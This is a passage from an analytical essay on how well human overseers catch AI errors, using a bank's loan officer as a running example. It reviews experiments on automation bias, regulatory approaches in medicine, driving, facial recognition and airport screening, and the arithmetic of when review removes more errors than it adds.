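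Sources might do better than explanations, because an overseer can open a source and read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes but abandoned 23 correct answers.

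When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's sources seemed to support the model, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder. The physicians had reason to give weight to sources, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the rest. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier laboratory research by another team in which sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Citations seem to help overseers except when they appear to support a mistake, which is when overseers most need another way to check the answer.

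### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to keep overseers from automatically accepting whatever is on the screen. The officer might have to record her own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, ask for the recommendation, or wait for it. Each gives her a chance to form her own view and then judge the system's against it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested all three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. People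 without the AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped much more than that on the AI's mistakes, it must also have led people to reject some good suggestions. With a system that is right more than 75% of the time, forcing might make people less accurate overall.

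Newer tests have not settled the matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, three of which included a deliberate error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but it did significantly better only than the group given the what-if questions. None of the groups given questions did significantly better than the group given none. One analysis that adjusted for differences between participants suggests that looking for assumptions made people less accurate. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the group given those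 questions showed the most over-reliance, so a bank that chose a design by asking its officers could end up with a less effective one.

Trials with clinicians are no more decisive. Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion brought no visible benefit in *From Tool to Teammate* or in the heart-sound trial. In favour of judging first, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions swayed some physicians, particularly when the suggestions appeared early. Judging first also leaves a record, so a bank that stores its officers' first judgements can see how often they then move towards the system's answer, and whether they were right to.

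### Learning from results

People who notice that advice is bad may still not know what to do instead. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) showed this with 1,263 people who guessed the number of dots in 16 pictures. After a first guess, each person saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edge of the picture and scaled up, so its estimate was much too low because the dots were denser in the middle. Some people learned how the algorithm worked and saw which areas it had counted, some learned the true number after each picture, some got both kinds of help and some got neither.

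The explanation helped people recognise the bias and move away from the algorithm's estimates, but their guesses did not improve. The 2022 abstract says that they got worse. Biermann (2024), in *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms*, is more cautious, because much of the decline disappears without the extremely low guesses. As Walter puts it, identifying a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. Someone who knows that an estimate of 1,000 is too low still has to decide whether the true figure is 1,500 or 3,000.

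Feedback supplied that missing information. People who learned the true number after each picture relied less on the algorithm and guessed better. Those who got both feedback and the explanation did about as well as those who got neither, so the explanation seemed to cancel the benefit of feedback. The experiment could not show why, but the result is a reason not to assume that each added remedy will help.

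Another 302 people, who also got both kinds of help, saw the algorithm succeed on every second picture, where the dots were evenly spread and counting near the edge worked. They followed the algorithm more closely on those pictures. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, but these participants could see what caused the errors and used the algorithm selectively. A bank whose system misjudges self-employed applicants might therefore do better to show officers a series of those cases, with the outcomes, than to tell them that the system is sometimes wrong.

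Walter recommends feedback for stable settings, in which the algorithm, the task, the data and the overseer stay the same. Useful feedback is harder to provide in lending than in a dot-counting task. A loan may take years to go bad, the developer may update the system in the meantime, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could let officers practise on old loans whose outcome it knows, but they would learn more about the kinds of people it used to accept than about those it wrongly refused.

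### Time, workload and how long the effects last

All these remedies take up the officer's time. A 20-hour course takes half a working week. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people waited 30 seconds for each suggestion, which would add 100 minutes to an afternoon of 200 files. Bo and colleagues' participants also took significantly longer when they had to work out the model's answer from its reasoning. If the bank adds a delay to make the officer think but keeps her quota, she has less time to open the payslips and may check less.

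Lighter caseloads would avoid that problem, though the evidence for them is indirect. If competing tasks cause complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, an officer with fewer files should miss less. But the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that too little work would not help either. None of these trials varied the number of cases, so a bank that halves caseloads, and doubles the cost of review, cannot use them to predict the benefit.

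These experiments also do not show how long any improvement lasts. Participants spent about ten minutes on Bo and colleagues' questions and about 15 on the meals or the dots. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it, and think it may suit new or occasional users best. First impressions may last longer, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. That is a reason to show a new officer some of the system's mistakes in her first week. Feedback has the advantage that it can continue for as long as she does the job.

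### Whether there is a limit to what a checker can do

Green thinks such improvements have an upper limit, because institutions ask people to judge systems that outperform them. Suppose the bank's system is right on 90% of applications, the officer is right on 80% from the same file, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 applications they disagree about 260, and the system is right in 180 of these. If the officer overrides the system whenever she disagrees, she corrects 80 mistakes and makes 180 new ones. Training that raised her accuracy to 85% would still leave the system right in 135 of 220 disagreements.

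The argument applies to an officer who acts on every disagreement, but she can instead override only when she is sure. If she is sure in 40 of the cases where she is right and ten of those where she is wrong, the bank ends up with 30 fewer mistakes. A less accurate judge can therefore improve on a more accurate one's decisions, as long as her confidence is a good guide to when she is right. But in some conditions of Bo and colleagues' study, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

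Experiments also suggest a limit to what interfaces and training can achieve. Bo and colleagues' participants answered 46% of the logic questions correctly, and would have answered 62% correctly if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model. Better interfaces and training could in principle close that gap, but would not fix the remaining 38%, where the person and the model were both wrong. In the meal experiment and the knee study, people working without AI also erred on some of the cases the AI got wrong. A remedy that only restores an overseer's independence is unlikely to make her more accurate than she would be alone, and to do better she needs more information.

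Information can make an answer much easier to check than to produce. The officer may be worse than the system at predicting defaults, but she can compare the account number on a record of missed payments with the applicant's own in a minute. If they differ, the system's greater skill at prediction doesn't matter. This is partly why explanations sometimes work. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation that directs the officer to page three of the file could make verification that easy, but one that lists the weights of 40 variables probably could not.

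Engineers can sometimes automate the checking. In Tan's demonstration, an AI wrote code defining the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and a fixed set of 23 automated checks tested the result. A given shape would get the same result however it was produced, and nobody had to be better than the AI at designing wings. But Tan points out that the checks cover only what somebody has managed to specify. A design can pass them all and still not meet the need it was meant for, much as a refusal can be based on accurate records and still be unfair.

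Expert overseers with good evidence in front of them can do well even when the system rarely fails. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI that was wrong in 120 of them. The researchers attributed harm to the pathologist adopting the AI's mistake in 12 of those 120. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 mistakes, since they may have misread some of those samples with or without the AI. But they could examine the tissue themselves, which gave them evidence that did not depend on the AI.

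An overseer has no such evidence when judging a forecast. The officer can confirm today that the missed payments belong to this applicant, but she cannot look up whether the applicant will repay next year. Green's limit applies fully to her judgment of the forecast, unless she knows something about the applicant that the system does not.

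## Whether regulators can write human error into their rules

Even if a bank cannot make its loan officer a reliable judge of forecasts, it could still work under rules that account for her mistakes. Regulators of medicine, roads, policing and airports have written such rules. Some only require warnings, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers keep overseers aware of automation bias. Others put products that encourage this bias under closer scrutiny, add a second checker, measure how often people miss things, or require the machine to be safe without anyone watching it.

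### Medical software that leaves no time to think

In 2016 the US Congress decided that some software for advising doctors is not a medical device. Its makers are exempt from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for devices, which can require them to get clearance before selling a product. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, two of which concern the doctor's own judgement. Criterion 3 requires the software to support her with recommendations, and Criterion 4 requires it to let her review their basis, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendations.

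In September 2022 the FDA used automation bias to decide which clinical software counts as decision support and which counts as a device. According to the copy of the guidance published by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency thought doctors might accept a single answer more readily than they would pick from a list, and that urgency makes the bias worse because doctors have no time to consider anything else. Software that gave one diagnosis, a risk score or an urgent alarm therefore failed Criterion 3 and counted as a device. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained this test to developers for the agency in *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*.

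The FDA expected doctors' review to protect patients less in these situations, so it kept the products under its own supervision rather than trying to rid doctors of the bias.

The FDA replaced its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with changes on 29 January. Law firms disagreed about how the new guidance treated automation bias and urgent decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) told clients that the FDA had removed its discussion of both, so more software would fall outside the device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) said the discussion of the bias had moved to Criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged.

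The FDA's text supports Cooley and Covington on urgency. Under Criterion 4, its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) repeats that automation bias increases when a doctor has no time to consider other information. In March, Faruq and Deoras (2026) told developers in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the FDA no longer considers urgency under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4. Software that fails any one criterion is a device, and urgent software already failed Criterion 4 in 2022, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device.

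Sheppard Mullin is more accurate about single recommendations. The FDA deleted its statement that doctors may accept a single answer more readily than they would choose from a list. Software that gives one specific answer still fails Criterion 3, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not the risk in the next 24 hours.

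An article in the National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This matters because automation bias is dangerous when the software is wrong, and in those cases the doctor is supposed to think of a better option.

The 2022 rule had weak support, however. Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only one article on automation bias, from 2004, which is still the only one the agency cites. A more recent trial by Spitzer and colleagues provides evidence against the rule. Radiologists followed GPT-4's mistakes more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single diagnosis, although the mistakes were not in the same cases. A developer who had added four more diagnoses to avoid the device rules might therefore have made doctors more likely to follow a wrong one.

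The assumption about urgency is safer, since people can't review what they have no time to read. Another weakness of Criterion 4 is that a doctor with plenty of time may still not carry out an independent review. The FDA recommends that developers make a review possible by giving doctors a plain-language account of how the software works and pointing out any missing data. The agency's only comment on whether doctors will do the review is that some developers may need to run usability tests.

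### Watching the driver or doing without one

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone instead of the road. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software failed to predict that she would cross its path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

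The investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had employed her to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long.

One response is to keep the driver responsible and have the car watch her. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It recognises that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better, so it requires the car to track the driver's hands and eyes. If she looks away for five seconds, the car must warn her, and it must intensify the warning within another three. If she still does not respond, it must begin to stop within ten more seconds. A driver who makes the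 car do this twice can lose the use of the system for the rest of the trip.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first warning and 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it must begin stopping. If Uber's operator had looked away when the sensors detected Herzberg, a car that met this rule could have warned the operator as late as 0.6 seconds before the impact. The rule is better suited to catching drivers who ignore the road for long periods.

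Watching a driver's eyes also does not show whether her mind has wandered, and UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that monitoring systems cannot detect this directly.

Even so, regulators have since given this monitoring a larger role. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments to the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments let a car overtake without asking the driver, and let drivers on motorways take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep looking ahead, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), which the European Transport Safety Council published after an earlier vote. The council objects that drivers pay less attention as cars do more, yet remain fully responsible for what the car does. Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring but worried that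 hands-off assistance comes too close to automated driving, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

British lawmakers chose not to rely on a driver to watch over a self-driving car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that a car does not qualify if it needs such a person to keep it safe or legal. Ministers must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives, and the person inside is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the car drives itself.

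Some of these cars will need a person to drive part of the journey, for example after leaving the motorway. The car must ask the person to take over in a way she can perceive, give her enough time to prepare, and keep driving safely in the meantime. When that time runs out, her immunity ends and the car must alert her again. Ministers must also require, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the car deals safely with the situation if she never responds, so the rules provide for human failure without relying on a theory of why people fail.

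The Act does not fully remove the problem of inattentive drivers. A car that is safe only with a driver watching cannot be authorised, but a manufacturer may still be able to sell it as driver assistance. The British approach also has little track record. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and as of 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

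At its June session, the UN forum allowed hands-off assistance and approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the systems' performance after selling them.

A banking regulator could likewise allow a lending system only if, working alone, it decided as well as a careful loan officer. This would be harder to check than road safety, where regulators can count crashes, because a bank cannot count its wrongful refusals.

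### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the people most likely to be stopped because of a false match may not get the second check.

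A trial in London shows why lawmakers wanted a rule that accounts for human error. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) is based on observations of police using the system and covers 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 matches and judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had been wrong about 14 of those stopped. If the 16 rejected matches were all wrong too, the officers had accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or 47%. This is only an estimate, because nobody checked the rejected matches.

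How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two officers accepts 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 36% of false matches (0.6 × 0.6). But they are looking at the same two photographs, paired by the same system, so their mistakes may overlap. Suppose half of the false matches are close lookalikes, of which each officer accepts 90%, and the other half are poor likenesses, of which each accepts 30%. Each officer still accepts 60% overall, but both accept 81% of the lookalikes and 9% of the poor likenesses, or 45% of all false matches. If the same matches always fool both officers, the second officer makes no difference and the figure stays at 60%.

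An older experiment suggests this worry is realistic. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared crews of two with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) could help if it means that neither officer knows what the other decided. But under the lawmakers' explanatory recitals, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. That log would not show whether the officers made careful comparisons or just clicked quickly. The second officer's check would be more useful if they had different evidence, such as a description of the suspect's height or tattoos, and did not see the system's score.

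A second checker also blocks some correct matches. If each officer wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for not stopping innocent people in the street. But a bank that required two officers to confirm every approval would turn away more creditworthy applicants.

### False images in airport luggage

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear, and this rarity makes the weapons harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

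Airports in Europe and the United States therefore use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener reports the weapon, the software displays a message that it was a test and removes the picture so that she can examine the bag. It also alerts her if she misses the weapon. The tests let her see weapons more often, give her immediate feedback, and show her employer how many she catches.

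A bank could do the same by hiding known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. It might attach another customer's missed payments to a copy of an old file and send no letter, whatever the officer decides. At two seeded errors a day, the bank would have 100 after 50 working days, enough to estimate her catch rate on them to within about ten percentage points. It would have to count her false overrides separately, because an officer who expects planted errors may start to reject good recommendations.

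The bank's figure would apply only to the kinds of error it had thought to plant. A bank may not know how its system will fail next year, whereas airport staff know what a gun looks like. If the seeded files all come from the same template, officers may also learn to recognise the template without getting better at catching real mistakes.

### Less review as cases add up

Utah is trying a rule that reduces human review in stages. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For patients 101 to 500, physicians review decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short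 list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician starts as a gate and later becomes an auditor. This treats human review as a temporary source of evidence about the system, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. A system that made a serious mistake with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out error rates above about 0.6%.

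These figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake. If they miss half, the system will look twice as safe as it is. A physician who has approved 80 sound prescriptions in a row may look less closely at the next one, so the evidence could get weaker as the state prepares to rely on it. The state could reduce this risk by having a second physician prescribe for some patients without seeing the system's choice. The pilot is two months old, so it is too early to judge how well the stages work.

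### When research changes faster than the law

Lawmakers have reason to hesitate before writing human error into law, because a statute may last for decades and psychologists can overturn a finding within a few years. This objection is stronger for some of these rules than for others, because they assume different things about people.

| Type of rule | Example | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
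| Warn the overseer | The AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias | People who know about the bias resist it better |
| Encourage a safer design | The FDA's 2022 rule on single recommendations | Doctors judge a list more independently than one answer |
| Add a checker | Two people to confirm a face match | The two will not make the same mistakes |
| Measure attention | UN rules on driver assistance | Drivers who look at the road are thinking about it |
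| Measure performance | False images in airport luggage | People who catch planted errors also catch real ones |
| Remove the need for a person | The UK's Automated Vehicles Act | Tests can show that the machine is safe alone |

The FDA's assumption about lists is already in doubt. The assumption behind warnings has partial support, because in the experiment on crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An officer with such training might question a bad refusal more often but still overlook a problem the system never flagged. The British rule depends least on psychology, but it needs good tests of the machine, which nobody has for many decisions.

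The science has also changed less than the objection suggests. Bainbridge described in 1983 how badly people monitor reliable machines, and researchers still find the same thing. They disagree mainly about causes and remedies. Most new experiments would not undermine a rule based only on the assumption that some people will fail to respond, such as the British requirement for what a car must do if its driver never takes over.

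Lawmakers can put the less certain parts of a rule in documents that regulators can revise. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency rewrote it after just over three years. The UN forum amended its driver-assistance rules less than two years after they came into force. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister can revise the statement of safety principles, and the new version takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects.

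The power to update a rule quickly also makes it easier to weaken the rule. When the FDA dropped its concern about single recommendations, its commissioner, Marty Makary, was calling for regulation to move "at Silicon Valley speed", according to Sheppard Mullin. The agency may have been right to drop it, given what Spitzer and colleagues found, but it cited no new research on automation bias. Lawmakers could require regulators to publish their evidence whenever they tighten or loosen a rule.

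## How much oversight is enough

A regulator who can revise a rule as research changes still has to decide what the rule should require. Existing laws and proposals suggest six standards, and a bank could meet any of them without protecting applicants.

| Standard | What the bank must show | How it could comply emptily | Which view it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is present | An officer takes part in each decision | She clicks "approve" without reading | None of the five, though it resembles the claim to human judgement |
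| She can intervene | She has training, information and authority to override | She never uses them | The AI Act's general duty |
| She follows a sound process | She spends enough time, judges first and gives reasons | She fills in the form after copying the system's answer | Applicants have a claim to human judgement |
| She catches a tested share of errors | She finds, say, 80% of known errors | She objects to nearly everything | Oversight counts only where tests show it works |
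| Review beats the machine alone | Fewer errors remain with her than without her | The bank buys a poor system that anyone could improve | Drop review where the machine decides better |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Harm stays below a set limit, whoever reduces it | The bank chooses the limit after seeing the results | Institutions should answer for AI |

The weakest standard requires only that a person be present. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions. This standard also does not satisfy people who think applicants have a claim to human judgement, because they want an officer to consider the case, not just sign it.

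The power to intervene matters more, since an officer cannot correct a mistaken refusal without it. But having that power doesn't mean she will use it, just as the students in Skitka's flight simulator could all have looked at the gauges, but not all of them did.

Rules about process go further and set out how the reviewer must examine a file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, pairs each condition in such rules with a measurement, which makes compliance harder to fake. To check competence, for example, an auditor measures how many planted faults the reviewer finds without the machine's help. To check that reviewers judge first, the auditor counts how many decisions have a judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the machine's.

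A regulator can also check whether officers have enough time. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. If 2,000 files a month need 15 minutes each, the bank needs 500 hours a month. With 250, its officers must skip half the files or rush their reviews. The paper cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This research is more direct evidence about workload than the experiments on AI advice, although the examiners were not checking a machine's work.

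### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the bank's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Two officers, Maria and Jonas, each catch 40% of the errors. Maria wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions, and Jonas 1%. Later, the developer reduces the system's error rate to 1%.

| Who reviews | System's error rate | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Total errors | Errors without review |
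|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 5% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 500 |
| Jonas | 5% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 500 |
| Jonas | 1% | 60 | 99 | 159 | 100 |

Maria makes the bank's decisions worse. The system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false overrides adds many errors. Jonas improves the original system. He is just as skilled when he oversees the better one, but he makes it worse because he corrects 40 errors and adds 99.

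A rule that set only a minimum catch rate would treat Maria and Jonas alike. A rule requiring review to do better than the machine alone would distinguish them, but Jonas would pass with the old system, where 395 errors remain, and fail with the new one, where 159 remain.

The general condition follows from the same arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. Let *Cm* be the cost of a missed error and *Co* the cost of a wrongful override. In an average decision, the reviewer prevents harm worth h × e × Cm, because the output must be wrong and she must catch it. She causes harm worth f × (1 − e) × Co, because the output must be right and she must overturn it. Review therefore does more good than harm if:

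**h × e × Cm > f × (1 − e) × Co**

If missing an error is as harmful as overriding a correct decision, review helps only when the reviewer's catch rate is more than (1 − e)/e times her false override rate, where e is the system's error rate. That threshold is 19 times at a 5% error rate and 99 times at 1%. Maria's catch rate is about 13 times her false override rate, which is too low at either error rate. Jonas's is 40 times his, so his review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 2.4%.

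The answer can change if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. With the improved system, Jonas's review is still worth having if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful override. If the system instead controlled a factory press that could crush someone's hand, and a wrongful override only stopped the press for a minute, even Maria's review would easily be worth having.

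The condition leaves out the time the review takes. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed mistake loses 10 hours, so checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. When the researchers told an AI reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching between the two near 4.5%. The experiment did not test people, but an officer who reasoned the same way would stop checking a system with a low enough error rate because checking would take more time than it saved, which is different from automation bias.

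The condition also rests on several assumptions. Someone must know which outputs were wrong, and a reviewer who catches an error must replace it with the right answer. All missed errors must be equally harmful, and so must all wrongful overrides. Review must have no side effects, such as making the developer less careful. The sum also leaves out purposes other than accuracy, such as giving an applicant a hearing.

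The least safe assumption is that *h* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the pictures showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. As these cells became more common, students missed a smaller share and raised more false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same shift in searches for rare targets.

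If Jonas reacted to the improved system in this way, he might catch only 25% of its errors but wrongly overturn only 0.2% of its correct decisions. He would then miss 75 errors and add 20, for a total of 95, slightly fewer than the system alone. A bank therefore has to measure its officers again whenever the system's error rate changes a lot.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

In that last example, Jonas is about as good as before at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but he wants more evidence before he objects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates this ability from this tendency using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is the ability to detect errors, and response bias is the tendency to report an error on given evidence.

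Imagine that each file leaves Maria with an impression of how suspicious the system's decision looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and her response bias is the level of suspicion at which she objects. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, both can be worked out from her catch rate and false override rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

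sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to object. Maria's sensitivity is about 1.6 and Jonas's about 2.1. The table shows what would happen with the original system if Maria's readiness to object changed but her sensitivity didn't.

| Maria's readiness to object | Catch rate | False override rate | Total errors (500 without review) |
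|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 64% | 10% | 1,132 |
| As now | 40% | 3% | 585 |
| Lower | 24% | 1% | 474 |

If a warning about automation bias only made the reviewer readier to object, she would catch more errors, 64% of them, but the number of wrong decisions would nearly double. A manager who persuaded her to object less often would make her review slightly helpful instead of harmful, even though she would catch fewer errors.

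*Measuring the Human Contribution* also gives a formula for the best threshold for objecting. If both mistakes are equally serious, Maria should object to a file only if it is at least 19 times as likely to look that suspicious when the decision is wrong as when it is right. With the improved system, the figure is 99. An officer who objects less as the system gets better may therefore be responding sensibly. A regulator should worry more about a fall in her sensitivity, which makes her a worse judge at any threshold.

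Langer and colleagues point out that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either quantity. Accuracy scores may not show which one has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that tests of accuracy and reliance miss how a design changes the amount of evidence people require. It reports that when the AI helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they required about as much evidence as they did without AI.

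### When fairness has no agreed right answer

To calculate a catch rate, someone must first decide which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues note that for unfair outputs, this means choosing a standard of fairness.

Suppose 80% of one group of applicants would repay a loan and 60% of another group would. The system predicts perfectly who would repay, and the bank approves exactly those applicants. The result is unfair under the 80% rule from the hiring example, because the lower approval rate is only 75% of the higher one, but fair under a rule that everyone who would repay should get a loan. Whether an officer who objects has caught an error or made a false override therefore depends on which rule applies.

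More data would not settle the choice between the rules, because they rest on different ideas of what a bank owes people. One rule requires similar chances of a loan across groups, perhaps because past injustice explains why fewer people in one group can repay. The other requires equal treatment of equally reliable borrowers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* observes that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

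Even after lawmakers choose a fairness rule, the officer may have no evidence that the system breaks it. A gap in approval rates appears only across many files, so even if she is conscientious, her sensitivity to that kind of unfairness will be close to zero. A test of fairness should therefore state its rule in advance and include whoever sees the totals, such as the technician in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case.

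For some judgements, such as the right sentence for a crime, lawmakers may never agree on a rule that a tester could apply. A standard for the process is more useful in these cases, because an inspector doesn't need to know the correct sentence to check that the judge heard the defendant, gave reasons and left room for an appeal.

### How many errors a test needs

Where right answers exist, the tester needs enough wrong outputs to measure how many the officer catches. Suppose a regulator requires a catch rate of at least 80%, and the bank plants 100 errors. An officer who catches 80 may have been lucky. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the margin of error for a share, gives a 95% range of about 80% to 93% for someone who catches 88. If the lower end must reach 80%, the pass mark is 88, since catching 87 would put it at 79%.

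Even a good officer, who catches 88% of errors in the long run, would have only a slightly better than even chance of passing. Using 400 seeded errors would lower the pass mark to 336, or 84%, but the test would take four times as much work.

Using real errors takes far longer. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, an officer has to review about 10,000 real cases to encounter 100 errors. At 50 files a day, that takes 200 working days, and someone must establish the right answer in every case. Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage screening, at well below 1% according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

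The false override rate is easier to measure because correct outputs are plentiful, but the limit on it can be very strict. With the improved system and a catch rate of 40%, Jonas's review helps only if he overturns less than about 0.4% of correct decisions. To show this with the same confidence in a test of 1,000 correct decisions, he would have to overturn none of them.

Seeded errors also affect the behaviour they are meant to measure. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on these. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the remaining images. When the researchers raised that share from 20% to 50% among the known-answer images, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

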